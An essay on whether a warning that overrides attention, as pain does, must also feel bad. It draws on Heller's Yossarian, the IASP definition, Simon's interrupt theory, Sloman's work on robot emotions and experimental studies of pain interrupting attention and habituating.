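# Pain as an interruption of attention, and whether an overriding warning must feel bad

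## Pain as a warning and pain as a bad feeling

Pain is the experience that usually goes with an injury or the threat of one. It draws a person's attention to part of the body, prompts them to protect it, and feels bad. Pain is commonly thought to exist because it warns of damage, and people born unable to feel it are indeed unusually prone to injury. But a fuel gauge or a road sign can warn people without hurting them, so pain's role as a warning does not by itself explain why it feels bad.

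Joseph Heller raises the question in his novel *Catch-22* (1961), a satire about American airmen in the Second World War. Lieutenant Scheisskopf's wife tells the bombardier Yossarian that pain is useful because it warns us of bodily dangers. Yossarian asks why God couldn't "have used a doorbell instead to notify us," or a celestial choir, or blue-and-red neon tubes in the middle of each person's forehead. She objects that people would look silly, but he doubts that they look any better writhing in agony.

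Yossarian's quarrel is with God, but the puzzle remains if we replace God with natural selection, as Vacchablogga's blog essay *The evolution of pain* (2020) does. The biologist Richard Dawkins (2011) had already asked why the brain does not just use "a little red flag, painlessly raised" to warn against repeating a harmful act.

People ignore doorbells, neon lights and flags, but pain is much harder to ignore. A fairer version of Yossarian's question is whether a warning would have to feel bad if it interrupted whatever a person was doing, put the safety of the body first, and held their attention even when they wanted to return to what they were doing. Such a signal is an interrupt in the engineering sense, and one that can't be ignored.

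### The terms, and a burnt tongue

Suppose a man at dinner is so absorbed in a friend's story that he takes a mouthful of soup that is far too hot. He jerks his head back, stops following the story, and for some seconds thinks only about his tongue.

Researchers have separate words for the several things that have happened to the diner. Nociception is the nervous system's detection and signalling of actual or threatened tissue damage. It can occur whether or not the person feels anything, so it doesn't strictly imply that the diner is in pain. *Nociception versus Pain*, a reference page from the University of California, San Francisco, includes a rise in blood pressure and the reflex that pulls a limb away from harm among the effects of nociception. In the diner, nociception begins in nerve cells of the trigeminal ganglion, which serves the face and mouth.

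The standard definition of pain, from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP), is "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience associated with, or resembling that associated with ...". *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) introduced this wording, the first revision since 1979. According to the accompanying notes, pain and nociception are different phenomena, and nobody can infer pain from activity in sensory neurons alone.

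That definition describes pain as an unpleasant experience, which makes it true by definition that pain feels bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain*, the notes to the 1979 version state that an experience that resembles pain but isn't unpleasant, such as a pricking sensation, should not be called pain. This is a decision about a word, and a sensible one for clinicians, who need to agree on what they are treating. But it doesn't answer Yossarian's question, because he can give up the word "pain" and still ask whether something else could have served the same purpose.

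Pain and bodily damage don't always occur together. An amputee can feel pain in a limb that is gone, and an anaesthetised thigh can be damaged without any pain. *The Pain System is Not a Bodily Disturbance Detector* uses such mismatches, along with the effects of thoughts and emotions on pain, to argue against the popular philosophical view that the pain system exists to track what is wrong with the body. Pain can reasonably be called a warning, as long as this isn't taken to mean that it measures damage accurately.

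Unpleasantness is how bad an experience feels, as distinct from its location, quality or strength. The diner can report that the burn is at the tip of his tongue, that it is scalding, that it is fading, and that it is nasty. Pain researchers call the first three the sensory side of pain and the nastiness its affective side. The two sides usually rise and fall together, so people rarely notice that they are describing different things.

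Valence is the wider notion of how pleasant (positive) or unpleasant (negative) a state is. For the diner, the story had positive valence and the burn had negative valence. The same kind of sensation can differ in valence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a tickle may be pleasant, unpleasant or neutral on different occasions.

Salience is the degree to which a stimulus draws attention, whether the stimulus is good, bad or neutral. The burn was highly salient, but the diner's name spoken at the next table would have been salient too, and so would the smell of fresh bread, which he might have enjoyed. Salience at ordinary strengths therefore does not require unpleasantness. Whether it does when a signal is so salient that a person cannot choose to ignore it is an open question.

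Habituation is the weakening of a response when the same stimulus is repeated. A diner might hear a refrigerator humming when he sits down but no longer notice it by the time his soup arrives. This is convenient for background noise but a problem for alarms, because an alarm that fades with repetition eventually stops protecting people. Any painless substitute for pain would have to cope with this problem.

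### Two senses of "aversive"

Scientists often describe a stimulus or state as aversive, which can mean two things. It is behaviourally aversive if the agent acts to end or avoid it, and it is felt as bad if the agent consciously experiences it as unpleasant. Observing the agent's behaviour can establish the first claim but is not enough to establish the second.

With the burnt tongue, the two go together. The man spits out the soup, reaches for cold water and blows on the next spoonful, so the state is behaviourally aversive. He also complains that it hurts, and nobody would seriously doubt that he feels it as bad, since he is a competent speaker with no reason to lie and everyone at the table has burnt their own tongue and knows what he means.

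An earthworm that writhes away from the point of a fish-hook is in a behaviourally aversive state by any reasonable test, but it is unclear whether the worm feels anything. Dawkins finds it plausible that earthworms, like plants, do not suffer at all, although he argues that non-human animals in general deserve the benefit of the doubt. In a comment on the field's terminology, the pain researcher M. Devor points out that a nervous system can produce even adaptive behaviour in response to a harmful stimulus without any conscious pain. Where the presence of pain is ambiguous, as with animals and with people who cannot report what they feel, he prefers the word "nociception", which leaves the matter open. IASP adds in its notes that an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or another animal.

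Pain can also occur without the action it usually prompts. A patient having a root canal may feel a good deal of pain and want to get out of the chair, but keep still because he expects more pain if the tooth is left untreated. More strangely, some patients report pain that does not bother them, and these reports need a closer look at the clinical evidence.

Much of the disagreement about pain's purpose comes from confusing these two senses of "aversive". A warning that works must, almost by definition, be behaviourally aversive, or at least lead the agent to do something about the danger. The claim that the warning must also feel bad needs a separate argument.

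### Three readings of "must feel bad"

The claim that an unignorable warning must feel bad can mean three things. The first is that such a warning is unpleasant by definition, just as a triangle has three sides. The second is that a painless warning of this kind is conceivable but would not work. The third is only that animals happened to evolve this way, and that a different history could have produced a painless override that worked equally well. This third reading drops the "must", but it belongs on the list because people who begin by asserting a necessity often retreat to it.

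A claim about definitions has to be settled by conceptual argument, and a single genuine counterexample would refute it. Experiments matter only insofar as they supply possible counterexamples, which would be states that seize attention and resist every effort to dismiss them but are not unpleasant. Whether a state counts as one also depends on what unpleasantness is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Armstrong held that the painfulness of pain consists in its power to evoke an urgent desire for the experience to stop. On that account, a signal that presses us to end it is already close to being unpleasant. The standard objection is that this reverses the order of explanation, since we seem to want the experience to stop because it is painful. If the objection is right, the pressure to end the experience is distinct from its unpleasantness, and defenders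 of the definitional claim have to show that the two cannot occur separately.

Philosophers disagree about whether even pain must feel bad. Daniel Dennett held that painfulness is essential to the common-sense concept of pain, but argued that this concept is incoherent. Colin Klein holds that a pain is a command to protect some part of the body, and that it need not be unpleasant. *Bad by Nature* defends the theory that pains are bodily episodes that are bad in some way, but denies that they are essentially conscious. A theory can therefore make badness part of the nature of pain without supporting the claim at issue here, which is about felt badness.

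Practical necessity calls for a different kind of evidence. The direct test would be to build or find a warning that is not unpleasant and see whether it protects its owner as well as pain does. If it failed, that would support the claim that a warning must feel bad in practice, but only weakly if the substitute was also easy to ignore. People born without pain lack both the interruption and the unpleasantness, so their injuries show that a body needs some warning, but not which part of pain protects it.

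The arguments for practical necessity are mostly about motivation. Information about damage could reach the brain painlessly, as information about colours and sounds does, but an agent might have the information and do nothing. Dawkins suggests that a brain with conflicting urges may be inclined to act against the interests of its own genes, and that pain keeps it from doing so. Vacchablogga counters with an imagined creature that feels only degrees of pleasure, a lot when its legs are sound and a little when they are broken. If the creature can compare the two states and wants as much pleasure as possible, it has good reason to look after its legs. But the essay concedes that a simple creature that cannot compare outcomes would have no motive to leave a mildly pleasant state, whereas pain would push it to leave at once. Pleasure alone would also do little to motivate a creature that is content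 with a fixed amount of pleasure and is sure of getting it.

The necessity, if it exists, may hold only for some agents. Dawkins similarly conjectures that a clever species might need less pain than a dull one, because it can work out for itself what to avoid. So anyone who argues for practical necessity has to specify which agent they mean and what it can do.

To judge whether the unpleasantness of pain is an evolutionary accident, it would help to know whether a painless override could have evolved in small steps from what animals already had, without too great a disadvantage. Alternatives that evolution could not plausibly have produced, such as a neon tube on the forehead, can be set aside. A creature with only pleasures is harder to dismiss because, as Vacchablogga notes, it would not obviously be harder to evolve than one with both pleasures and pains. It would also help to know how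 often unpleasant warnings arose independently. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Pain and Unintelligent Design*, supposes that pain, like the eye, evolved separately in several lineages. If so, accident looks less likely, since the same accident would have had to happen repeatedly. But biologists can compare behaviour and nerves across species far more easily than feelings, so the difficulty of telling whether an earthworm feels pain arises for every lineage.

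McGinn mainly asks why pain hurts as much as it does. He argues that severe pain works like an insurance policy. In the wild a broken limb usually means death, so selection favoured animals that felt severe pain, even where half as much would normally have been enough. This may well explain pain's intensity, but it assumes that the warning was already unpleasant. McGinn allows that in a perfect world a perceptual system would alert us to danger without pain.

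The choice between the readings matters to anyone who breeds, treats or builds agents that have to look after themselves. If a warning can override attention without feeling bad, an agent can be cautious without suffering. If it cannot, giving an agent an alarm it cannot ignore also gives it something to suffer from, and removing the suffering removes the protection. Vacchablogga connects this question to proposals to eliminate pain by genetic engineering, which would arguably be a mistake if pain were necessary to inform or motivate us, and which deserve a more open hearing if it is not. The choice of reading also affects what an observer can conclude from behaviour. Under the definitional reading, proof that an animal feels an alarm it cannot set aside would also prove that the animal is in distress. Under either of the other readings, the distress would need separate evidence.

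## What an interrupt is and why an agent with several goals needs one

Most computer programs of the early 1960s pursued a single goal more tenaciously than any person does. The psychologist Ulric Neisser thought this showed how little they resembled people, whose thinking begins in feeling and serves many motives at once. Herbert Simon replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), which explains how a mind that can attend to only a little at a time could still serve many motives. The idea that emotion is a kind of interrupt comes from this paper.

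### Simon's two mechanisms

Simon starts from the claim that the brain is basically a serial processor, one that does only a few things at a time. He accepts that much happens outside awareness, but argues that people can attend to only a few items at once, and that parts working in parallel would need a coordinator that itself had to work serially.

A processor like this works through a hierarchy of goals. Simon's example is a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street. The walker has to walk the length of a block, cross an intersection, and check whether he has reached the 1400 block. Walking a block is itself made up of steps with the left and right foot. Every step serves the goal of reaching the 1400 block, so a walker who ran only this program would keep going until he arrived, even if he became very hungry.

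The walker therefore needs a mechanism for ending work on a goal. A routine can stop when it has succeeded, done well enough, run out of time, or failed at everything it tried. The processor can then turn to another goal. Goals can be queued, so that the agent finishes a game of chess before eating, or scheduled, so that it sleeps at regular times. A single goal can also include several conditions, as when a hungry gentleman wants roast beef, legally obtained, and eaten with a knife and fork. Simon concludes that a serial processor can serve many needs in these ways without any special mechanism for emotion.

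But a queue works only if the agent notices each need well before it becomes critical. The chess player can't finish the game before dodging a stone flying at their head. For such emergencies, Simon adds an interrupt system. It must monitor for trouble continuously, or nearly so, while the main task goes on, and it must be able to stop that task, either for good or until the emergency is over. Simon lists three triggers: loud or sudden events that warn of danger, bodily needs such as thirst that have passed a threshold, and associations in memory that arouse anxiety. His list doesn't name pain, but a burn fits the first category because it is sudden, intense and a sign of danger.

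The argument would change little even if the brain did far more in parallel than Simon supposed, because the body would still limit what an agent can do at once. As Simon points out, most behaviour uses a large part of the sensory and motor system, so a person cannot duck and lean over a chessboard at the same moment.

### What Simon ascribes to emotion

Simon says an interrupting stimulus has three effects: it replaces the current goals with new ones, arouses the autonomic nervous system (which readies the body for action), and produces feelings of emotion. In his conclusion he equates emotion with the interruption mechanism, but he says he will largely ignore the arousal and the feelings. He assumes that the feelings come last, when the person senses the bodily arousal, so the interruption would already be under way before anything felt bad.

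The mechanism does not require the signal to be unpleasant, even for learning. A hungry rat can learn where in a maze it will get a shock, and Simon explains this by the shock's power to redirect the rat's attention. He calls it "irrelevant" whether the interrupting stimulus also punishes the rat. He mentions painful consequences only as the result of an interruption that failed to meet the need, which may make the next response hastier and worse.

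This is weak evidence that a painless interrupt would work, since Simon left feelings out by choice and never asked whether a creature could do without them. But his design does suggest why an interrupted agent would act. He uses "motivation" for whatever controls attention at a given time, so once a signal has taken control and set a new goal, the agent needs no further reason to pursue it. That seems right for a simple program, but less obviously so for a person, who can notice an urge, think about it, and decide not to act on it.

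### The cost of being interruptible

An agent must ignore most noises to finish anything, but it must still be able to drop its work to avoid being hit by a stone. The psychologist Alan Allport described this as a conflict between continuity of engagement and openness to interruption, and Christopher Eccleston and Geert Crombez later drew on this idea in their model of how pain interrupts people. *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, a book chapter on the computational sources of suffering, makes the same point about plans, arguing that an agent should commit to one plan instead of switching between several, but remain willing to reconsider it.

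Practice can ease the conflict. Simon describes an unskilled cyclist who keeps breaking off a conversation to attend to the road. As he improves, he learns to keep his balance while talking, so he has fewer emergencies and shows less emotion. Habituation to burns, by contrast, would reduce the interruptions even though the danger arose just as often.

### Emotions as control signals

Simon says little about how one part of a mind stops all the others. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) propose a mechanism in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*. They describe the mind as a set of largely independent processors, each with its own job, under a top-level processor that works like a computer's operating system. The processors exchange two kinds of signal. One has an internal structure that carries a message, such as an instruction or a description of the world. In their theory, emotions depend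 on the other kind, which has no content and spreads through the whole system much as a hormone does, switching some processors on and others off.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird give the example of a person watching television alone in an empty house who hears a door open. The fright interrupts the viewing and puts the whole system into a state of readiness before the person has worked out who is there or what to do. An alarm without content can be fast because no high-level process has to interpret it first. They hold that an emotion also maintains the new priority until it is satisfied or abandoned. This goes beyond Simon, and it matters for pain, which would be of limited use if it caught a person's attention but didn't hold it while their hand was still on the stove.

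In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, a global control signal need not be unpleasant, since one of their five basic emotions is happiness. But happiness arises when a plan is going well, and it leads the agent to continue. The emotions that make an agent stop, give up or withdraw (anxiety, sadness and disgust) are all unpleasant, so the theory offers no pleasant example of a signal that halts the current task. Desire is a better candidate. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* treats an acute craving as an interrupt, as when a shopper sees a favourite chocolate and forgets what he came in for. But the chapter also counts such cravings among the things that increase suffering, so they are not a clear example either.

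Oatley and Johnson-Laird separate the control state from the full experience. A speaker may talk loudly and lean forward but not feel angry until somebody asks why he is angry. If they are right, a state can organise behaviour for a while before the person feels it. They also say that pain is not an emotion, although it may lead to one, so we can't simply apply their account of emotion to pain.

### Component or by-product

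The AI researchers Sloman and Croucher argue in *Why robots will have emotions* (1981) that emotions come from interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions. For example, the violation of one motive can disturb the processes that serve another. In *What Are Emotion Theories About?* (2004), Sloman restates the argument that an intelligent robot with limited resources in a fast-changing environment needs quick, rather stupid processes that can interrupt slower, cleverer ones. He concludes that any robot built this way will be capable of emotional states, whether or not its designers wanted them.

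Sloman complains that many readers took the 1981 paper to say that intelligence requires emotions. The paper claims only that the mechanisms intelligence requires can produce emotions as a side effect. Sloman (1990) adds in *Emotions*, a post to an online discussion group, that feeling an emotion takes further mechanisms, with which the system monitors itself. A robot without these mechanisms could have an alarm, and a disturbance caused by it, without feeling either.

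Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002) dispute this in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, an IBM research report. They want emotion to be a working component that coordinates the different levels of the system. They argue that if emotion is only what happens when processes collide, designers will have to foresee each kind of collision and write a response to it. A general emotion mechanism would spare designers this work and help the agent cope with situations nobody foresaw. They also cite experiments in which changing people's emotional state changed their memory, perception and attention.

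The experiments count against the view that human emotion does nothing, but they don't show that every intelligent agent needs it. Sloman makes a similar point about the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who had argued from patients with frontal-lobe damage that intelligence requires emotion. Damage that impairs both may have affected a mechanism that both depend on. Sloman and the IBM team also disagree partly about what "emotion" means. Sloman accepts that an alarm can reorganise the whole system, but he calls the resulting state "emotion", while the IBM team uses the word for the mechanism that causes it.

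The more useful part of the IBM report is its distinction between arousal and valence. Arousal determines how far an emotion's influence reaches. Strong arousal narrows attention, and arousal also lets an important event take over awareness. Valence marks the event as good or bad for the agent's goals. Alvarado and colleagues treat the two as independent, and in their design arousal is what captures attention. They include valence for reasons other than interruption. They want the agent to have a motive to avoid emotional pain, and they describe felt pain and pleasure as feedback that helps the agent regulate itself.

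### The parts of an interrupt

"Interrupt" covers several things that can occur separately, and an observer can check for each one. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* distinguishes the early ones using the example of a pedestrian who is planning his dinner when a car comes straight at him. His senses have to detect the danger, an alarm has to reach the rest of the system, and he has to stop both walking home and thinking about dinner. Oatley and Johnson-Laird add that the new priority has to last, and Simon adds that the old task may resume. The system also needs some way to tell when to drop the new priority.

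| Part | What to check | Could it exist without valence? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Does the agent register the danger while busy with something else? | Yes. Nociception can occur when the person feels nothing. |
| Broadcast | Does the alarm reach the systems that plan and act? | Yes. A signal without content can do this. |
| Suspension | Does the current task stop without a decision to stop it? | Yes. The alarm needs control over the task, and nothing more. |
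| Persistence | Does the alarm keep its hold until the agent has dealt with the danger? | Yes, if the agent has no means of silencing it. Otherwise this is open. |
| Release | Does the alarm end when the danger does? | Yes, if a fixed test can tell that the danger is over. Otherwise this is open. |
| Return | Does the agent pick up the old task where it left off? | Yes. This takes a record of where it stopped. |

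A "yes" here means that the part could do its job without a pleasant or unpleasant state, though the human version may still have one. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* uses "valence" for a quick estimate of how good or bad a state would be for the agent. Detection may well need valence in this sense, because a detector has to sort dangerous conditions from harmless ones. But a thermostat also sorts temperatures into acceptable and unacceptable, and few people would infer that it feels discomfort.

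Making an alarm persist is harder. An engineer can do it by giving the agent no way to turn the alarm off, much as computer designers can reserve certain interrupts that a program cannot disable. But an agent that can redirect its own attention can, to some extent, turn the alarm off itself. Something must then keep it from doing so too early. Unpleasantness is an obvious candidate, because the agent is free to think about something else but the pain goes on bothering it. Whether a painless mechanism could work as well in such an agent depends as much on the agent's abilities as on the alarm.

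Release raises a related problem when the agent does not know the remedy. Someone who steps on a thorn can pull it out, but someone with a sore back may have to try a dozen positions before finding one that helps. An on-off alarm would not guide him while he searched, but a signal that weakened as he got closer to the right position would, provided he was disposed to reduce it. That disposition would make the signal behaviourally aversive, whether or not he felt it as bad.

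An alarm can also be too persistent. Simon notes that an intense stimulus that keeps interrupting may disrupt the response it called for. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* applies this to pain: a person who can think of nothing else will not find a way to end it. A good override therefore takes attention away from the old task but leaves enough for the new one.

### When an override is worth its cost

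Interruptions take up time and cause missed opportunities, and many turn out to be unnecessary. In *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, Nesse and Schulkin (2019) explain why natural selection would not eliminate these false alarms. When a threat is uncertain, the best threshold for a defence depends on how burdensome the defence is and how much harm would follow without it if the danger were real. A defence that imposes little burden and protects against a catastrophe should go off often, even though it will usually be a false alarm, like a smoke detector set off by burnt toast. They call this the smoke detector principle.

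Suppose that an interruption sets an agent back by 1 unit, that the damage would set it back by 100, and that interrupting always averts the damage. If the chance of damage is *p*, an interruption prevents an average loss of 100*p* units, so it is worthwhile whenever *p* is greater than 1 in 100.

Now suppose that each alarm has a 2 in 100 chance of being real, and that the alarm sounds 100 times. On average, 98 of the alarms are false. The agent loses 100 units to the interruptions but averts two injuries that would have meant a loss of 200. The alarm will seem far too sensitive to the agent, but the agent is 100 units better off with it.

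The threshold assumes that interrupting always prevents the damage. If it worked only half the time, the threshold would double to 2 in 100, and the agent in the example would do equally well on average whether or not it interrupted its task. An alarm about an injury that the agent can't prevent or limit disrupts its work without any benefit.

The harm done by an interruption also depends on what the agent is doing. For an animal fleeing a predator, stopping to tend a wounded leg might do 50 units of harm instead of 1, and the threshold would rise to 1 in 2. Nesse and Schulkin report that endorphins, the body's own painkillers, reduce sensitivity to pain in severe danger, when the animal has to act despite its injuries. So pain does not override everything. But the animal need not weigh its leg against its life at that moment, because natural selection has in effect already set the threshold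 to reflect that tradeoff.

Experience can also change the threshold. Unlike habituation, repeated damage can make the pain system more sensitive, which Nesse and Schulkin point out is useful because the damage may mean that existing protection is inadequate. But a lower threshold leads to more pain, which may lower the threshold again, and they suggest that this loop contributes to chronic pain.

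They cite how often people can take painkillers safely as evidence that much pain is a false alarm. But an alarm that is unnecessary most of the time can still be worth having. They also report that patients with osteoarthritis who take anti-inflammatory drugs tend to damage their joints faster.

These calculations don't include how the alarm feels, so they would give the same result for an unfelt signal that interrupted just as reliably. Natural selection doesn't act against suffering that leaves an animal's reproduction unaffected, so the principle can explain why people have so many useless pains without explaining why pains are unpleasant. The principle does, however, suggest a problem with warnings that are easy to ignore. An agent that has sat through 98 false alarms has good reason to disregard the next one, but the policy is worthwhile only if the agent still responds.

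## How pain interrupts people, and how far it can be ignored

Psychologists studying pain and attention long focused on whether distraction relieves pain. In *Pain Demands Attention*, Eccleston and Crombez (1999) pointed out that this question is secondary, because it assumes that pain has already captured the person's attention. They asked how and why pain captures attention, and proposed a model of pain as an interruption of attention. Many later experimenters have tested parts of the model.

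### Attention as selection for action

Eccleston and Crombez define attention as selection for action. The senses take in far more than anyone can respond to, and attention picks out what will control the person's behaviour next. Other psychologists have pictured attention as a filter that keeps out irrelevant information, or as a limited resource that tasks share. The selection-for-action view owes much to the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice, who argued in 1986, much as Simon had, that a person pursuing one goal must remain open to interruption by a more important one.

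On Eccleston and Crombez's account, attending to a pain already involves an urge to escape it, so a person doesn't first notice the pain and then work out what to do. They believe this urge appears early both in evolution and in a person's development. If they are right, pain is behaviourally aversive from the moment it captures attention.

Their example is a party guest who, like the diner with the soup, burns his tongue while a friend is telling a story. The pain interrupts his listening, but the friend is still talking, and people who break off an activity usually feel some urge to finish it. So the guest's attention switches rapidly between his mouth and the story until the pain fades. The model therefore predicts that pain has a strong advantage in competing for his attention but does not take it over completely.

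In the model, threat mediates the interruption, meaning that a painful stimulus interrupts people because they register it as threatening. Other factors moderate how strongly it interrupts. Pain interrupts more when it is intense, new or unpredictable, and when the person expects the worst or pays close attention to bodily sensations. Strong emotion about something else can make it interrupt less.

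If pain interrupts people because it is threatening, a painless signal that they took seriously as a sign of danger might stop them just as effectively. But threats usually frighten people, and fear is unpleasant too, so the model doesn't by itself show that a warning could work without any bad feeling.

### Measuring the interruption

In older experiments on distraction, a volunteer might add numbers while holding a hand in cold water, and the experimenter would record how long the volunteer could bear the cold. Eccleston and Crombez credit a 1971 study by J. Walker with accidentally introducing the opposite measurement, of how pain affects performance on a task. Walker gave students painful shocks while they performed a demanding motor task. The task did not increase their tolerance of the shocks, but the shocks made them worse at the task. In what is now called the primary-task method,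 experimenters give people a task, tell them to ignore everything else, and measure how much a painful stimulus slows them or increases their errors.

Crombez, Baeyens and Eelen used this method in 1994 with painful heat. They asked students to distinguish noises lasting 100 milliseconds from noises lasting 200. According to Eccleston and Crombez, five seconds of heat at 46°C, which none of the students had felt before, interfered considerably with the task even though they had been told to ignore it. The interference was greatest at the beginning.

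Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues (1996), in *The disruptive nature of pain*, used electric shocks and measured more closely how the disruption changed over time. Volunteers judged whether tones were high or low in pitch. Some tones came 100 milliseconds after the shock began, some 1,500 milliseconds after it began, and others a second after it ended. The shock disrupted performance most at 100 milliseconds. At 1,500 milliseconds the volunteers were still in pain but did no worse than with the control stimulus, a picture of a woman's face.

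However, a shock differs from a picture in other ways besides being painful. It is a sudden sensation on the skin, which few people have much practice ignoring. An unexpected but painless buzz on the arm might also have disrupted the task, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect was due to pain.

### Interruption by threat

Experimenters can test the role of threat more cleanly by changing what people expect without changing the shock. Crombez and his colleagues did this in *Attentional disruption is enhanced by the threat of pain* (1998). Thirty-eight healthy volunteers did the tone task while receiving mild shocks, and half believed that a very painful shock would come as well. Just after a mild shock began, it disrupted these volunteers more than the others. Both groups received the same kind of mild shock, so the extra disruption must have come from what the volunteers expected.

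The threat of pain affects some people more than others. Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues, in *When somatic information threatens, catastrophic thinking enhances attentional interference*, compared students who tend to think catastrophically about pain with students who do not. The experimenters threatened intense pain but delivered only mild shocks, which disrupted the catastrophic thinkers' attention more.

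Even a painless sign that pain is coming can interrupt people. Eccleston and Crombez describe a 1982 experiment by Dawson and colleagues, in which people did worse on a task while they could see a signal that a shock was coming than while they could see a signal that meant no shock. But a shock disrupted them less when they knew it was coming. Van Damme, Crombez and colleagues, in *Impaired disengagement from threatening cues of impending pain*, likewise report that people have trouble moving their attention away from a visual cue that signals pain.

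These experiments show that pain interrupts more when it is threatening. Testing the model's stronger claim, that pain interrupts because it is threatening, would require a pain that people did not find threatening at all. Eccleston and Crombez suggest producing one through counterconditioning, which means repeatedly pairing pain with something good. In animals, this weakens or eliminates defensive responses to the pain. In 1999 they knew of nobody who had achieved this effect in humans.

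The experiments also don't separate threat from unpleasantness. A volunteer waiting for an intense shock is probably uneasy, and unease feels bad. To show that threat alone causes the interruption, researchers would have to test whether a signal of harm interrupts people who calmly expect it as much as it interrupts uneasy volunteers.

### Carrying on with several tasks

The tone task is much simpler than most of what people do when they are in pain. In *The interruptive effect of pain in a multi-task environment* (2012), Van Ryckeghem, Crombez and colleagues therefore had sixty students alternate between three tasks. Before each figure appeared, a word on a screen indicated whether to name its shape, shade or orientation. One task sometimes came with a shock to the wrist, and the students knew which one. Half the students received a mild shock of 1 milliampere. The others received the strongest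 shock they were willing to tolerate, which averaged about 4 milliamperes.

When the shock arrived with the figure, students took 707 milliseconds on average to answer, compared with 669 on a painless task. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the strong shock did not have a reliably larger immediate effect than the mild one.

The shock had a clearer effect on the next trial. Students took 751 milliseconds to answer if the previous trial had included a shock, 82 milliseconds longer than if it had been an ordinary painless one. The delay averaged 125 milliseconds in the group with strong shocks and 38 in the group with mild ones. The shock had ended nearly two seconds before the new figure appeared. After a shock, students also took longer to answer when they switched tasks than when they repeated the same one (770 milliseconds against 731), but switching made no difference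 after a painless trial.

Van Ryckeghem and colleagues suggest that the students could predict the moment of the shock and tried hard to protect their performance, which left them less able to prepare for the next task. The students may also have kept thinking about the pain. If either explanation is right, experimenters who measure performance only during a painful stimulus can miss a good part of the disruption it causes. But the team had not run this kind of experiment before, and they ask for a replication.

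### Which tasks suffer

In *The interruptive effect of pain on attention* (2012), Moore, Keogh and Eccleston tested which kinds of attention pain disrupts. They ran a separate experiment for each of seven attention tasks, which healthy adults did with painful heat, with harmless warmth and with no heat. Pain impaired performance on three tasks. One was the n-back task, in which people say whether each item matches the one they saw a set number of items earlier. Another required switching between tasks, and the third required dividing attention. Pain did not impair performance on the other four, which included watching for a target over a long period and responding to an item while ignoring its neighbours.

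Warmth is a better control than a picture because it differs less from painful heat. However, Attridge, Keogh and Eccleston (2016), in *The effect of pain on task switching*, point out that in the switching experiment the extra time people needed to change tasks rose reliably with harmless warmth but only tended to rise with pain.

Everyday activities may be less vulnerable to pain than the n-back results suggest. Keogh, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *The Disruptive Effects of Pain on Complex Cognitive Performance and Executive Control*, recruited 62 adults and applied painful heat to the ankles of half. The volunteers cooked a simulated breakfast, starting five foods at different times so that all would be ready together. Meanwhile, they laid as many places as they could at a table on a separate screen. Pain had no significant effect on the cooking, which the experimenters had told them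 was their main goal. But those in pain laid fewer places, about 33 on average compared with 38.

Keogh and colleagues think that people in pain may put what matters most to them first and neglect secondary tasks. This fits the model well, but the evidence is thin. The analysis excluded ten people who did the breakfast task incorrectly, and the number of places was one of six measures of performance on the task. If the measures were independent and pain had no effect, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one would reach the usual level of significance.

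The same volunteers also made words from two sets of letters. Pain did not significantly change how many words they found or how often they switched between the sets. Yet those in pain remembered switching more often than the others did, so they may have felt more interrupted than they were.

Attridge and colleagues (2016) found a similar mismatch. In their first study, 44 staff and students did two switching tasks with and without painful heat. They rated the pain at about 47 out of 100 and its intrusiveness at 45, but it had no reliable effect on their speed or accuracy. This may be partly because the tasks were hard to follow. The analysis excluded more than a quarter of the volunteers, most of them because they did no better than chance on one of the tasks.

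The team then tested large samples of the public online, using seven versions of the switching task. People who were already in pain answered slightly more slowly than people who were not, whether or not they had to switch, but pain did not increase the extra time that switching took. Natural pain may interrupt more than laboratory pain because it is less predictable and more threatening. But the team did not assign people to be in pain, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how well they had slept.

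In *People in pain make poorer decisions*, Attridge, Pickering and colleagues (2019) found that among 1,322 people online, those in pain made more mistakes in a shopping task. They then gave the task to 44 healthy people, who made more mistakes during painful heat than without it. Differences between people can't easily explain the second result, because the same people took part in both conditions.

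*Attentional interference by pain in a dishabituation procedure* (De Paepe and Crombez, 2022) most directly challenges the claim that pain has a special power to interrupt. Volunteers had to say as quickly as possible whether a circle was blue or yellow, while ignoring painful stimuli or painless touches. Both slowed them down, and the experimenters found no difference between the two. The experiment could have missed a small difference, but its result supports the suspicion that the earlier comparisons with pictures exaggerated how much pain itself adds to the interruption. *Do Tonic Itch and Pain Stimuli Draw Attention towards Their Location?* similarly reports that longer-lasting itch and pain both slowed people's responses to visual targets.

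In experiments, pain often makes people somewhat slower or less accurate, especially when they have to hold several things in mind, though not on every task. It is less clear how much of this effect is specific to pain. Attridge, Eccleston and colleagues acknowledge in *Headache impairs attentional performance* that findings on exactly how pain affects attention are inconsistent, perhaps because researchers have studied different kinds of pain. They also acknowledge that few studies try to replicate the basic results.

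An alarm has to do more than interrupt someone briefly. A painless touch may delay an answer about a coloured circle as much as a painful one does, but it would not make someone leave a hot bath. The delay measures how well a signal gets a person's attention, but it is a much poorer guide to whether the signal can keep that attention or get the person to act.

### Getting used to pain

Pain would be a poor alarm if people could get used to it as they do to a refrigerator's hum. Eccleston and Crombez argue that pain does not readily lose its power to interrupt. In *Habituation and the interference of pain with task performance* (Crombez, Eccleston and colleagues, 1997), 24 healthy volunteers received repeated shocks during the tone task. The interference just after the start of each shock weakened with repetition, as it did with the control stimulus, but the interference from pain had not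 completely disappeared by the end of the experiment.

Some bodily responses fade much more slowly. Eccleston and Crombez cite work by Hardy, Wolff and Goodell on the skin's electrical response to painful heat, a common measure of arousal. This response disappeared only after repeated exposure over up to 100 days. It returned as soon as the volunteers experienced unrelated stress, or when the heat became unpredictable.

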